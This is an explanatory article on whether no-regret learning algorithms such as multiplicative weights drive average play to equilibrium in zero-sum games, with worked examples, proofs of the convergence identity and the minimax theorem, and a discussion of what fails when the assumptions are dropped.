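# Do no-regret learning algorithms converge to equilibrium in zero-sum games?

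## What are a zero-sum game, an equilibrium and regret?

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses, as in chess, two-player poker or rock-paper-scissors. A Nash equilibrium of such a game is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A no-regret algorithm is a rule for playing a game repeatedly. In the long run, a player who follows it earns at least about as much per round as the best single action would have earned against the same opposing moves. The player can do this without calculating an equilibrium or even knowing the whole game. Two players who follow such rules might still end up at an equilibrium, and game theorists have studied versions of that possibility since about 1950.

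If both players' regret per round shrinks to zero, the averages of the strategies they have used approach equilibrium. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) proves this for a class of games that includes every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. The strategies used in a given round may not converge, and the same paper lists earlier results in which learning algorithms diverge, cycle or behave chaotically in very simple zero-sum games. Multiplicative weights, probably the best-known no-regret algorithm, converges only in the average sense, as *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) notes.

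### The game and its value

The row player picks a row of a payoff matrix A, and at the same moment the column player picks a column. The column player then pays the row player the entry where the two cross, so the row player wants that entry to be large and the column player wants it to be small. A game with two actions each is enough to show nearly everything:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
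| **Row 1** | 2 | −1 |
| **Row 2** | −1 | 1 |

An opponent can exploit a predictable player in this game. If the row player always plays row 1, the column player will choose column 2, and if the row player always plays row 2, the column player will choose column 1. Either way, the row player loses 1. A predictable column player loses 2 or 1, depending on the column. So with fixed actions the row player can guarantee only a payoff of −1, and the column player can guarantee only a loss of no more than 1. These guarantees don't determine where between −1 and 1 the row player's payoff will fall.

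Randomising closes that distance. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. Write x for the row player's and y for the column player's. The expected payment is then xᵀAy, the sum of all the matrix entries, each weighted by the probability that the players land on it. Von Neumann's minimax theorem is the equation

max over x of (min over y of xᵀAy) = V = min over y of (max over x of xᵀAy).

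On the left, the row player commits to a mixed strategy first and the column player replies to it; on the right, the order is reversed. The order makes no difference in mixed strategies, although one would expect the player who goes second to have an advantage, as Freund and Schapire (1996) remark in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*. V is the value of the game. The row player can guarantee an expected payoff of at least V, and the column player can keep the row player's expected payoff from exceeding V.

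In the example, suppose the row player puts probability p on row 1. The expected payoff is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 against column 1, and −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p against column 2. The first rises with p and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at p = 2/5, where both are 1/5. The column player's calculation is the same because the matrix is symmetric. If the column player puts probability q on column 1, the row player earns 3q − 1 from row 1 and 1 − 2q from row 2, and the larger of these is smallest at q = 2/5, where it is again 1/5. Both players therefore put probability 2/5 on their first action, and the value of the game is 1/5. Karlin and Peres, in *Game Theory, Alive* (2015), solve small games by equalising payoffs in this way, and they interpret the value as a price. Here, a column player would want to be paid at least 1/5 per round to play.

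### How far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium

Learning algorithms rarely land on an equilibrium exactly, so one needs a measure of distance. The usual one is the duality gap:

gap(x, y) = maxᵢ (Ay)ᵢ − minⱼ (Aᵀx)ⱼ.

Here (Ay)ᵢ is the row player's average payoff from playing row i against y, and (Aᵀx)ⱼ is the column player's average loss from playing column j against x. The first term is the most the row player could get against y, and the second is the least the column player could lose against x. The actual payoff xᵀAy always lies between them, so the gap is never negative. *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (Robinson, 1951) states this inequality near its start. The gap is also the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response, so it is zero exactly when neither can gain by switching, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

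Suppose both players choose by tossing a fair coin, so x = y = (1/2, 1/2). Against this y, the row player would earn 1/2 from row 1 and 0 from row 2. Against this x, the column player would lose 1/2 with column 1 and 0 with column 2. The gap is therefore 1/2 − 0 = 1/2. When both toss coins, the row player's expected payoff is 1/4, so the row player could gain 1/4 by switching to row 1, and the column player could gain 1/4 by switching to column 2.

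A related quantity, exploitability, belongs to one strategy rather than to a pair. It is how much a best-responding opponent gains against that strategy relative to the value of the game. The row player's coin toss lets the opponent push the payoff from 1/5 down to 0, so its exploitability is 1/5. The column player's coin toss lets the payoff rise from 1/5 to 1/2, so its exploitability is 3/10. These add up to 1/2, the duality gap, and they always will, because V cancels:

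gap(x, y) = [V − minⱼ (Aᵀx)ⱼ] + [maxᵢ (Ay)ᵢ − V].

(Some authors use "exploitability" for the duality gap averaged over the two players, which would be 1/4 here. Their numbers need converting before any comparison.)

This way of splitting the gap also explains why equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game are interchangeable. Neither bracket can be negative, the first depends only on x, and the second depends only on y. A pair is an equilibrium when both brackets are zero. So if (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria, then (x, y′) and (x′, y) are too, and all of them have the same payoff V. Most games lack this property. When two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, "both keep left" and "both keep right" are equilibria, but if one driver keeps left and the other keeps right, they crash. Nash (1950) noted in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that equal payoffs across equilibria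 are a feature of the two-person zero-sum case and can fail elsewhere. This matters for learning because two players who never communicate have no way to agree on which equilibrium to aim at, and in a zero-sum game they don't need to agree.

A game can have many equilibria. In an exercise from Karlin and Peres, the payoff matrix has rows (3, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 2). The row player's only optimal strategy is the third row, but the column player can put any probability between 1/3 and 2/3 on the first column. "Converging to equilibrium" therefore means that the duality gap goes to zero, or equivalently that the strategies come arbitrarily close to the set of equilibria. The strategies may still keep changing forever without settling on one equilibrium. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) explicitly distinguishes convergence to the set from convergence to a single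 equilibrium.

### What an equilibrium strategy leaves on the table

In the 2 by 2 game, the row player's equilibrium strategy (2/5, 3/5) earns exactly 1/5 against either column, and therefore against any mix of the two. That is good protection against a clever opponent. But if the column player always plays column 1, the equilibrium strategy still earns only 1/5, while row 1 would earn 2. In other games, an equilibrium strategy may earn more when the opponent makes mistakes, but it does not adapt to exploit them.

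Freund and Schapire give this as one of three reasons to be dissatisfied with computing an equilibrium and playing it. The other two are that the player may not know the matrix, and that the matrix may be too large for linear programming, the standard method of solution. They concede that these problems can't be avoided in a single round. Over many rounds, a player can hope to learn, and regret measures how well the player has learned.

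### Regret

A player's regret after T rounds is the total payoff of the best single action in hindsight minus the total payoff the player received. For the row player, with xᵗ and yᵗ the strategies in round t, that is

Regret = maxᵢ Σₜ (Ayᵗ)ᵢ − Σₜ (xᵗ)ᵀAyᵗ.

The column player's regret is defined the same way, with the signs of the payoffs reversed. Allowing a fixed mixed strategy as the benchmark wouldn't change the regret, because a mixed strategy's expected payoff can't exceed that of the best action in it.

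Suppose the column player plays columns 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 over five rounds. The row player starts with row 2, then in each later round plays the best reply to the column played in the previous round.

| Round | Column | Row 1 would earn | Row 2 would earn | Row chosen | Received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
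| 5 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| **Total** | | **4** | **−1** | | **−2** |

Playing row 1 in every round would have earned the row player 4. The row player earned −2, so the regret is 4 − (−2) = 6. The column player earned 2, while the better fixed column, column 2, would have earned only 1, so the column player's regret is 1 − 2 = −1. Negative regret means that the player did better by switching than any fixed action would have done.

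The equilibrium strategy would have earned an expected 1 over these rounds, for a regret of 3. Against the opponent who always plays column 1, its regret grows by 2 − 1/5 = 9/5 every round. A no-regret algorithm's regret per round must tend to zero or below whatever the opponent does, so always playing an equilibrium strategy does not qualify.

Any such rule has to randomise at least some of the time, as the paper *Conditional Universal Consistency* stresses. In the example game, an opponent who can predict the row player's choice can answer row 1 with column 2 and row 2 with column 1, so that the row player loses 1 in every round. Whatever mixture of columns the opponent has played, always choosing one of the two rows would have earned at least the game's value, 1/5, per round on average, so the regret is at least 6/5 per round. Multiplicative weights randomises by keeping a weight on each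 action, multiplying it after every round by an exponential of the action's latest payoff, and choosing actions with probabilities proportional to the weights.

Regret compares the player with the best single fixed action because no learner can meet the stricter standard of the best action in each separate round. In the table, the stricter standard earns 2 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 8, which makes the player's shortfall 10 instead of 6. Karlin and Peres consider two actions, exactly one of which yields 1 in each round, with a fair coin deciding which. The best action in each round earns T over T rounds, while every learner earns T/2 on average, so the shortfall grows in proportion to T whatever the algorithm. Against the best fixed action, some algorithms have regret that grows more slowly than T.

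Researchers call the round-by-round version dynamic regret. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (2026) points out that the sum of the two players' dynamic regrets equals the sum of the duality gaps over all rounds. In the five rounds above, the gaps are 3, 2, 3, 3 and 2, which add up to 13, and the dynamic regrets are 10 and 3. Small dynamic regret for both players would therefore mean that they were close to equilibrium in most rounds, which small ordinary regret does not imply.

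Ordinary regret also holds the opponent's moves fixed, so it ignores how the opponent might have reacted if the player had acted differently. Karlin and Peres show that this can hurt the player outside zero-sum games, using a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who copies the player's last move. Minimising regret leads the player to defect constantly and lose 8 in nearly every round, instead of the 1 they would lose by cooperating.

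### What the players see, and which strategy counts

Under full feedback, a player learns after each round what every action would have earned. In round 1 above, the row player would see both numbers, 2 and −1. Freund and Schapire assume this kind of feedback. Under bandit feedback, the row player would see only the −1 that row 2 earned. The name comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). *Gambling in a rigged casino*, by Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, studies a gambler who has to find the best machine while learning only from the ones they play. No-regret algorithms exist for both settings, though a bandit learner has to spend some rounds trying actions that look bad.

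The other distinction is between the average strategy, x̄ = (x¹ + … + xᵀ)/T, and the current strategy, xᵀ, which is the one used in the latest round. Researchers call these the average iterate and the last iterate. After the five rounds, both players' averages are (3/5, 2/5), and the duality gap of that pair is 4/5 − (−1/5) = 1. The current strategies are row 1 and column 2, with a gap of 2. The players' regrets were 6 and −1, which sum to 5, or 1 per round, the same as the gap of the averages. The two are equal in every two-player zero-sum game, and the convergence of the averages depends on this equality.

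### Where the ideas came from

Von Neumann presented the minimax theorem at a Göttingen seminar in December 1926 and published it in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928). Émile Borel had written about zero-sum games a few years earlier without proving the theorem, and Kjeldsen, in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (2001), finds it credible that von Neumann worked independently of him. In a 1949 RAND Corporation report, George Brown suggested solving a game by having each player repeatedly best-respond to the opponent's accumulated past play (fictitious play), and Robinson proved in 1951 that this method approaches the game's value. The first no-regret rules came from David Blackwell's *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956) and from James Hannan in 1957. Hannan's rule was a smoothed best response to the opponent's past play, and for decades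 few people outside his circle knew the details. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, in *A Conversation with James Hannan* (2010), attribute this partly to his cryptic writing and describe how computer scientists rediscovered the work in the 1990s. Two of those computer scientists, Freund and Schapire, turned a prediction algorithm by Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth into a method for playing repeated games in their 1996 paper and in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999), and used its regret bound to give a short new proof of von Neumann's theorem.

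## Why does average play approach equilibrium when both players have low regret?

The argument has two parts that can be checked separately. The first shows that some rules keep a single player's regret small against every opponent. The second uses a few lines of algebra to derive the duality gap of two players' average strategies from their regrets.

### Why always playing the past best action fails

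Under the learning rule called follow the leader, a player chooses whichever action has the highest total payoff so far. This works well against an opponent who never changes, but an adversary can defeat it even when the player has only two actions. Suppose action 1 yields 1/2 in round 1 and action 2 yields 0, and the two actions then alternate in yielding 1, starting with action 2.

| Round | Totals before the round | Leader | Action 1 pays | Action 2 pays | Received |
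|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | tie | 1/2 | 0 | at most 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 and 0 | action 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/2 and 1 | action 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3/2 and 1 | action 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3/2 and 2 | action 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The leader always has a payoff of zero in the next round. After T rounds, the better action has a total payoff of T/2, while the player has at most 1/2, so the regret is at least (T − 1)/2. Regret per round therefore tends to 1/2 rather than zero. *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) gives essentially this example, except that the player chooses a point on a line instead of one of two actions.

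The player moves all of the probability from one action to the other each time the leading action changes, even though the lead is never more than half a point. A better rule shifts the probabilities only slightly when the lead is small.

### Multiplicative weights, step by step

Let n be the number of actions, and let gᵢ(t) be the payoff, between 0 and 1, that action i would earn in round t. The player fixes a step size η > 0 in advance, then proceeds as follows.

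1. Before the first round, give every action a weight of 1.
2. In each round, play each action with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight.
3. After the round, multiply the weight of each action i by exp(η gᵢ(t)), and go back to step 2.

An action's weight is therefore exp(η × its total payoff so far). If one action's total payoff exceeds another's by d, it is exp(ηd) times as likely to be played. A very large η makes the rule almost the same as follow the leader, and an η close to zero makes the player nearly ignore past payoffs. Freund and Schapire state the rule for losses instead of payoffs, and multiply each weight by β < 1 raised to the power of the action's loss. Setting β = exp(−η) gives the same probabilities.

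### Why its regret is small

The idea of the proof is easiest to see in a simpler problem, which opens Rakhlin and Kleiner's lecture *Online Learning* (2008). A forecaster answers a series of yes-or-no questions with the help of N experts, one of whom is never wrong. The forecaster follows the majority of the remaining experts and, after each question, dismisses every expert who was wrong. Each mistake means that at least half of the remaining experts were wrong, so after M mistakes at most N/2ᴹ remain. The perfect expert is never dismissed, so N/2ᴹ must be at least 1, and M is therefore at most log₂ N. With 1,000 experts, the forecaster makes at most nine mistakes.

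No action in a game is perfect, so multiplicative weights reduces a poorly performing action's share of the weight instead of eliminating the action. The counting argument still works if we track total weight instead of the number of experts left. The version below adapts the one in the textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* to payoffs.

Let W(t) be the total weight at the start of round t, so W(1) = n. Let G be the total payoff of the best single action over T rounds, and let U be the player's own total expected payoff. The regret is G − U.

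**The total weight is at least the best action's weight.** After T rounds the best action alone has weight exp(ηG), so

W(T + 1) ≥ exp(ηG).

**The total weight can grow fast only if the player earns a lot.** Let xᵢ(t) be the probability of action i in round t, and let u(t) = Σᵢ xᵢ(t) gᵢ(t) be the player's expected payoff in that round. Since xᵢ(t) is the action's share of the total weight,

W(t + 1) / W(t) = Σᵢ xᵢ(t) exp(η gᵢ(t)).

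The right-hand side is the average of an exponential. It would equal exp(η u(t)) if all the actions paid the same, and otherwise it is larger. An inequality of Wassily Hoeffding's limits the excess: for payoffs between 0 and 1, the average is at most exp(η u(t) + η²/8). (The logarithm of the average, as a function of η, starts at 0 with slope u(t), and its second derivative is the variance of the payoff under some reweighting of the actions. A number between 0 and 1 has variance at most 1/4, and Taylor's theorem halves this.) Multiplying the ratios over all T rounds gives

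W(T + 1) ≤ n exp(ηU + η²T/8).

**Put the two together.** Take logarithms of both bounds and divide by η:

G − U ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT/8.

The term (ln n)/η is the cost of starting with no idea which action is good, and a small step size makes it large. The term ηT/8 is the cost of overreacting, and a large step size makes that one large. They are equal at η = √(8 ln n / T), which gives

Regret ≤ √(T ln n / 2).

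The regret per round is then at most √(ln n / (2T)), which tends to zero as T grows. The number of actions, n, has little effect because the bound depends on it only through ln n, which is less than 14 for a million actions.

With the alternating payoffs again and T = 10,000, follow the leader has a regret of about 5,000. For multiplicative weights with η ≈ 0.024, the regret bound is 59. Its actual regret is about 30, because the player never puts more than about 50.3% probability on the action whose next payoff is zero.

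The proof doesn't restrict how the payoffs are generated. The opponent may know the player's learning rule and, as Freund and Schapire explicitly allow, may even see the player's mixed strategy before replying. The opponent just can't see which action the player then draws.

Textbooks differ in the constant. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses a simpler inequality than Hoeffding's and gets √(2T ln n), twice the sharper bound of √(T ln n / 2), which it leaves as an exercise. *Prediction Learning and Games* also shows that the sharper bound is the best possible in general.

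The best step size depends on T, which a player may not know. One solution is to play in periods of doubling length and restart the algorithm in each with the best step size for that length, which multiplies the regret bound by about 3.41. A better solution is to use a shrinking step size of √(8 ln n / t) in round t. *Prediction Learning and Games* proves that the regret is then at most 2√(T ln n / 2) + √(ln n / 8), so not knowing T roughly doubles the bound.

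Payoffs in real games seldom lie between 0 and 1. If they span a range of width R, the player divides them by R before using the rule, and the regret bound grows by a factor of R. Adding a constant to all the payoffs does not affect the player's choices, since it multiplies every weight by the same factor.

Multiplicative weights is one of many rules with this kind of guarantee. Freund and Schapire remark that the details of their algorithm matter little for the results that follow, and that the older rules of Hannan and Blackwell would also work (Hannan's requires the player to know the whole matrix). Another rule in *Prediction Learning and Games* gives each action a weight proportional to the regret for not playing it, or zero if that regret is negative. Its bound is √(Tn), which is worse than that of multiplicative weights when there are many actions but still grows more slowly than T.

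### The theorem

Now let two players play T rounds of a zero-sum game with payoff matrix A. They use mixed strategies x¹, …, xᵀ and y¹, …, yᵀ, which they may choose in any way at all. As before, the row player's regret is

R₁ = maxᵢ Σₜ (Ayᵗ)ᵢ − Σₜ (xᵗ)ᵀAyᵗ.

and the column player's, with the signs reversed, is

R₂ = Σₜ (xᵗ)ᵀAyᵗ − minⱼ Σₜ (Aᵀxᵗ)ⱼ.

The total payment Σₜ (xᵗ)ᵀAyᵗ appears in both lines with opposite signs, because whatever one player received the other paid. Adding the two regrets makes it disappear:

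R₁ + R₂ = maxᵢ Σₜ (Ayᵗ)ᵢ − minⱼ Σₜ (Aᵀxᵗ)ⱼ.

What remains depends on the column player's strategies only through their sum, and likewise for the row player's. The sum of the yᵗ is T times the average strategy ȳ, so Σₜ (Ayᵗ)ᵢ = T(Aȳ)ᵢ. In the same way Σₜ (Aᵀxᵗ)ⱼ = T(Aᵀx̄)ⱼ. Therefore

R₁ + R₂ = T [maxᵢ (Aȳ)ᵢ − minⱼ (Aᵀx̄)ⱼ],

and the expression in brackets is the duality gap of the pair (x̄, ȳ). Dividing by T,

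**gap(x̄, ȳ) = (R₁ + R₂) / T.**

If both players use no-regret algorithms, the right-hand side tends to zero or below. The gap is never negative, so it tends to zero, and the average strategies approach equilibrium. Farina (2023), in *Learning in games*, calls this a folk theorem and proves it with the same calculation.

The identity holds exactly after every round, whatever algorithms the players use. The two algorithms can differ, and neither player needs to know what the other is doing.

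The calculation uses the zero-sum property once, to cancel the payments, and linearity once, to turn a sum of payoffs into the payoff against an average. Orabona proves a more general version, where the payment is any function f(x, y) that is concave in the maximising player's choice and convex in the minimising player's. The payments cancel as before, but averaging now gives an inequality, so the gap is at most (R₁ + R₂)/T.

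### Only the sum of the regrets has to be small

The identity depends only on the sum of the two players' regrets, so average play approaches equilibrium as long as that sum grows more slowly than T, even if one player's regret does not.

In fictitious play, the classic case, both players follow the leader. The table of alternating payoffs shows that follow the leader is not a no-regret algorithm. Robinson's theorem of 1951 nevertheless implies that when both players use it in a zero-sum game, their summed regret grows more slowly than T. *Optimism Without Regularization* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) states her result in these terms and derives convergence of the averages from the summed regret alone. The alternating payoffs cause high regret because an adversary chooses them to do so. In fictitious play, the payoffs come from an opponent who is also following the leader,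 and they cause much less regret.

So the averages approach equilibrium if both players use no-regret algorithms, but they can also do so without them. The advantage of no-regret algorithms is that each player can bound their own regret (R₁ for the first player) without assuming anything about the opponent, whereas Robinson's result depends on both players using the same rule in a zero-sum game.

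### Four rounds by hand, and ten thousand by the bound

The game from the previous section has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1), value 1/5, and an equilibrium in which both players put probability 2/5 on their first action. Suppose both players use multiplicative weights and multiply each action's weight by 2 to the power of its latest payoff. This large step size (η = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 on the unscaled payoffs) makes the movement in their probabilities visible.

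In round 1 all the weights are 1, so both players toss a fair coin. Row 1 would earn 1/2 and row 2 would earn 0. The row player's weights become 2^(1/2) ≈ 1.414 and 1, and the probability of row 1 rises to 1.414/2.414 ≈ 0.586. Column 1 would cost the column player 1/2 and column 2 nothing, so that player's weights become 2^(−1/2) ≈ 0.707 and 1, and the probability of column 1 falls to 0.414. The next rounds follow in the same way (all figures rounded):

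| Round | Probability of row 1 | Probability of column 1 | Row 1 earns | Row 2 earns | Column 1 costs | Column 2 costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.586 | 0.414 | 0.243 | 0.172 | 0.757 | −0.172 |
| 3 | 0.598 | 0.271 | −0.188 | 0.458 | 0.793 | −0.195 |
| 4 | 0.487 | 0.158 | −0.527 | 0.685 | 0.461 | 0.026 |
| **Total** | | | **0.028** | **1.315** | **2.512** | **−0.341** |

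The row player is playing row 1 too often, so the column player moves away from column 1. By round 3 this has made row 2 the better row, and in round 4 the row player shifts back towards it. Meanwhile, the column player far overshoots 2/5.

The expected payments over the four rounds add up to 0.630. Always playing row 2 would have earned 1.315, so the row player's regret is 0.685. Always playing column 2 would have brought the total payment to −0.341, so the column player's regret is 0.971. The regrets add up to 1.656, or 0.414 per round. The average strategies put 0.5426 on row 1 and 0.3357 on column 1. Against the average column strategy, the best row earns 1 − 2(0.3357) = 0.3286. Against the average row strategy, the best column pays 1 − 2(0.5426) = −0.0852. The difference between these two values is the duality gap, 0.414, which equals the total regret per round.

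Four rounds are too few for the regret bound to be informative. With this step size, the bound is about 4.1 for each player, several times their actual regret.

For T = 10,000 the players should use a much smaller step. The payoffs range from −1 to 2, a width of 3, so the best step size on the unscaled payoffs is √(8 ln 2 / 10,000) / 3 ≈ 0.008, and a payoff of 1 raises an action's weight by less than 1%. Each player's regret is then at most

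3 × √(10,000 × ln 2 / 2) ≈ 176.6,

and the duality gap of the averages is at most 2 × 176.6 / 10,000 ≈ 0.035. In this game that pins the strategies down quite well. If the row player's average puts more than 2/5 on row 1, its exploitability is twice the excess, and if it puts less, its exploitability is three times the shortfall. The average probability of row 1 must therefore lie between 0.388 and 0.418. By the same reasoning, the average probability of column 1 must lie between 0.382 and 0.412.

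None of this applies to the strategies in use in round 10,000, which may still be circling the equilibrium at a distance.

### A proof of the minimax theorem

The identity doesn't assume that the game has a value, and neither does the regret bound. Together they can therefore prove that it has one, which is von Neumann's theorem. One direction is easy and needs no learning: a player who commits first can't do better than one who replies, so

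max over x of (min over y of xᵀAy) ≤ min over y of (max over x of xᵀAy).

To prove the reverse inequality, Freund and Schapire let only one player learn. In the notation used here, the row player uses multiplicative weights for T rounds, while the column player sees xᵗ in each round and replies with the cheapest column against it. Let ε be the bound on the row player's regret per round. Then:

- The left-hand side above is at least min over y of x̄ᵀAy, because x̄ is one of the strategies that the row player could commit to.
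- This is at least the average over the rounds of min over y of (xᵗ)ᵀAy, because a column player who may choose a new reply in each round pays no more than one who must keep a single reply.
- That average is exactly what the column player paid per round, because the column player did choose the cheapest reply each time.
- The payment per round is at least max over x of xᵀAȳ, minus ε, because the row player's regret per round is at most ε.
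- Finally, max over x of xᵀAȳ is at least the right-hand side above, because ȳ is one of the strategies that the column player could commit to.

The left-hand side is therefore at least the right-hand side minus ε. Neither side depends on T, and ε tends to zero as T grows, so the two sides are equal.

Kandasamy, in *Learning in Games*, and Orabona prove the theorem with two learners instead. The argument is the same, with R₁ + R₂ in place of R₁. The identity also covers the version with one learner. A column player who always plays a best reply has regret of at most zero, so the gap of the averages is at most R₁/T.

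These proofs also show how to compute approximately optimal strategies. Running the procedure for T rounds produces two strategies, x̄ and ȳ, and a bound on how far from optimal they can be. Freund and Schapire point out that in the version with one learner, the column player can always reply with a single column, so ȳ uses at most T different columns. In a game with 1,000 rows and payoffs between 0 and 1, the regret bound above guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 after ln(1,000) / (2 × 0.1²) ≈ 346 rounds. The column player therefore has a strategy within 0.1 of optimal that mixes at most 346 columns, even if the game has billions of them. This requires finding the best column in each round, and Orabona notes that doing so means solving an optimisation problem exactly.

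Freund and Schapire mainly used the method for boosting, which combines many weak prediction rules into an accurate one. The row player puts weights on n training examples, and the column player picks a prediction rule. The row player's payoff is 1 for an example that the rule gets wrong and 0 for one it gets right, so multiplicative weights shifts weight towards the examples that recent rules got wrong. Suppose that for any weighting, the column player can find and pick a rule whose weighted error is at most 1/2 − γ, which is only slightly better than guessing. The row player's payoff is then at most 1/2 − γ per round. By the regret bound, each example is wrong in at most a fraction 1/2 − γ + √(ln n / (2T)) of the T rounds. Once this is below 1/2, a majority vote of the chosen rules is right on every training example. For 10,000 examples and γ = 0.1, that takes 461 rounds. AdaBoost, their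 refinement of this method, does not require γ to be known in advance.

Their later paper, *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights*, analyses the algorithm by using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the player's mixed strategy is from a comparison strategy, instead of tracking the total weight. It reaches similar conclusions about games.

### Average payoffs approach the value

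Low regret for both players also settles how much they earn. Let u be the average payment per round. By the definition of the row player's regret, u = maxᵢ (Aȳ)ᵢ − R₁/T. The best row against any column strategy earns at least V, so u ≥ V − R₁/T. The same reasoning for the column player gives u ≤ V + R₂/T. Hence

V − R₁/T ≤ u ≤ V + R₂/T.

If both players use multiplicative weights for 10,000 rounds in the example game, the average payment must be within 0.018 of the game's value, 0.2.

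Each side of this inequality depends on only one player's regret. A row player with low regret gets at least about V per round against any opponent, without computing an equilibrium. Freund and Schapire derive this guarantee and add that the player may earn much more than V against a weak opponent. Farina notes an extreme case: if the opponents draw their strategies from the same distribution in every round, a low-regret player's average strategy converges to a best response.

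Here, unlike in the convergence of the average strategies, a small sum of regrets is not enough. Suppose that in the example game the players repeat the following five rounds forever:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | |
| Column | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | |
| Row player receives | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −3 |

Each player uses their first action in two rounds out of five, so after every cycle the average strategies are exactly the equilibrium and the duality gap is zero. But the row player loses an average of 3/5 per round in a game whose value to them is 1/5. Playing either row in every round would have earned them 1 over the five rounds, so their regret is 4 per cycle. The column player's is −4, and the two sum to zero, as the identity requires. The column player correctly anticipated the row player in four of the five rounds, but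 the average strategies don't show this because they record how often each player used each action, not which actions coincided. A row player using a no-regret algorithm could not keep losing at this rate.

### The averages approach a set, and may never settle

As the duality gap tends to zero, the average strategies approach the set of equilibria. If the game has only one equilibrium, as the example game does, the averages converge to it.

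When a game has several equilibria, the averages may keep moving. In the earlier game with rows (3, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 2), row 3 is the row player's only optimal strategy, but any probability from 1/3 to 2/3 on column 1 is optimal for the column player. Suppose the row player always plays row 3, while the column player plays column 1 once, column 2 twice, column 1 four times, column 2 eight times, and so on, doubling the length of each run. The column player loses 2 in every round whichever column they play, so their regret is zero. The row player's regret is never more than 1, because row 1 would have earned 3 in each round with column 1 and 0 in the others, and its total is at most one point more than row 3's, which happens at the end of each run of column 1. The duality gap of the averages after T rounds is therefore at most 1/T. But the average probability of column 1 never converges,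 because it falls to 1/3 by the end of each run of column 2 and rises to about 2/3 by the end of the next run of column 1.

Both players could even be using no-regret algorithms that follow this script as long as the opponent does and switch permanently to multiplicative weights at the first departure. The example shows that low regret alone can't guarantee convergence to a single equilibrium, though this would be an odd way to play, and it doesn't show that multiplicative weights itself behaves like this. The lack of convergence doesn't harm a player who only wants a strategy that is hard to exploit, since each average along the way is nearly optimal.

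## Which conditions does the theorem need, and what fails without them?

The identity gap(x̄, ȳ) = (R₁ + R₂)/T includes both players' regrets. It assumes that both averages run over the same rounds, that the payoff matrix is the same in every round, and that payoffs are linear in each player's strategy. The regret bound for multiplicative weights also assumes that payoffs stay within a fixed range, that the player has finitely many actions, and that the player sees what each action would have earned. Some of these assumptions only shorten the proof, but without others, both players can have zero regret and still have average strategies that are not an equilibrium.

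### When only one player learns

In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the value of the game is 0. If the column player always plays rock, a row player who uses multiplicative weights soon plays paper almost every time and scores almost 1 per round. This fits Freund and Schapire's guarantee that a learner gets at least about the value against any opponent, and possibly much more against a weak one. But the row player's average strategy is then almost pure paper, and an opponent who played scissors against it would win nearly every round. The average strategy's exploitability is therefore close to 1, the worst possible in this game.

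The column player's regret accounts for this. That player lost about 1 per round and would have won about 1 per round with scissors, so the regret is about 2 per round, and so is the duality gap of the averages. One can also isolate the row player's share of the gap. Let u be the average payment per round. The best fixed column would have held the row player to u − R₂/T, and this is also what x̄ earns against its worst column. Therefore

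exploitability of x̄ = V − u + R₂/T,

which here is about 0 − 1 + 2 = 1. The row player's own regret doesn't appear in the formula. A player's average strategy is safe if the opponent had low regret and the player didn't earn much less than the value, because then no column would have done much better against it.

So the opponent has to be hard to beat, but it doesn't have to be a learner. In the proof of the minimax theorem, for example, the opponent plays best responses.

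### Separate averages, not the joint record

Now suppose the players repeatedly cycle through the six non-tied outcomes of rock-paper-scissors, one per round. In each cycle, each player uses every action twice, wins three times and loses three times. No fixed action would have earned more than 0 against an opponent who uses all three equally often, so both regrets are zero after every cycle. Both players' average strategies are then (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the equilibrium strategy.

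The joint record differs from equilibrium play, which would produce a tie in a third of the rounds. A player could also exploit its pattern. When the row player plays rock, the column player plays paper half of the time and scissors the other half, so rock earns 0 on average, while scissors would earn 1/2.

A record like this is a coarse correlated equilibrium, meaning a distribution over joint actions from which no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed action. A Nash equilibrium also requires the players to randomise independently, so *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026) states the theorem for the product of the two averages, in which each player draws from their own average regardless of what the other draws. A simple way to play an average strategy is to store the history, pick a past round at random and use the strategy from that round. The players must pick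 their rounds independently, because if both replay the same round, they reproduce the correlated record.

### Weighted averages need weighted regret

Early rounds often reflect little learning, so one might want later rounds to count for more. Give round t the weight wₜ, and let W be the sum of the weights. If both players multiply every payoff in round t by wₜ before adding up, the payments still cancel, and the same algebra gives

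gap(weighted averages) = (weighted R₁ + weighted R₂) / W.

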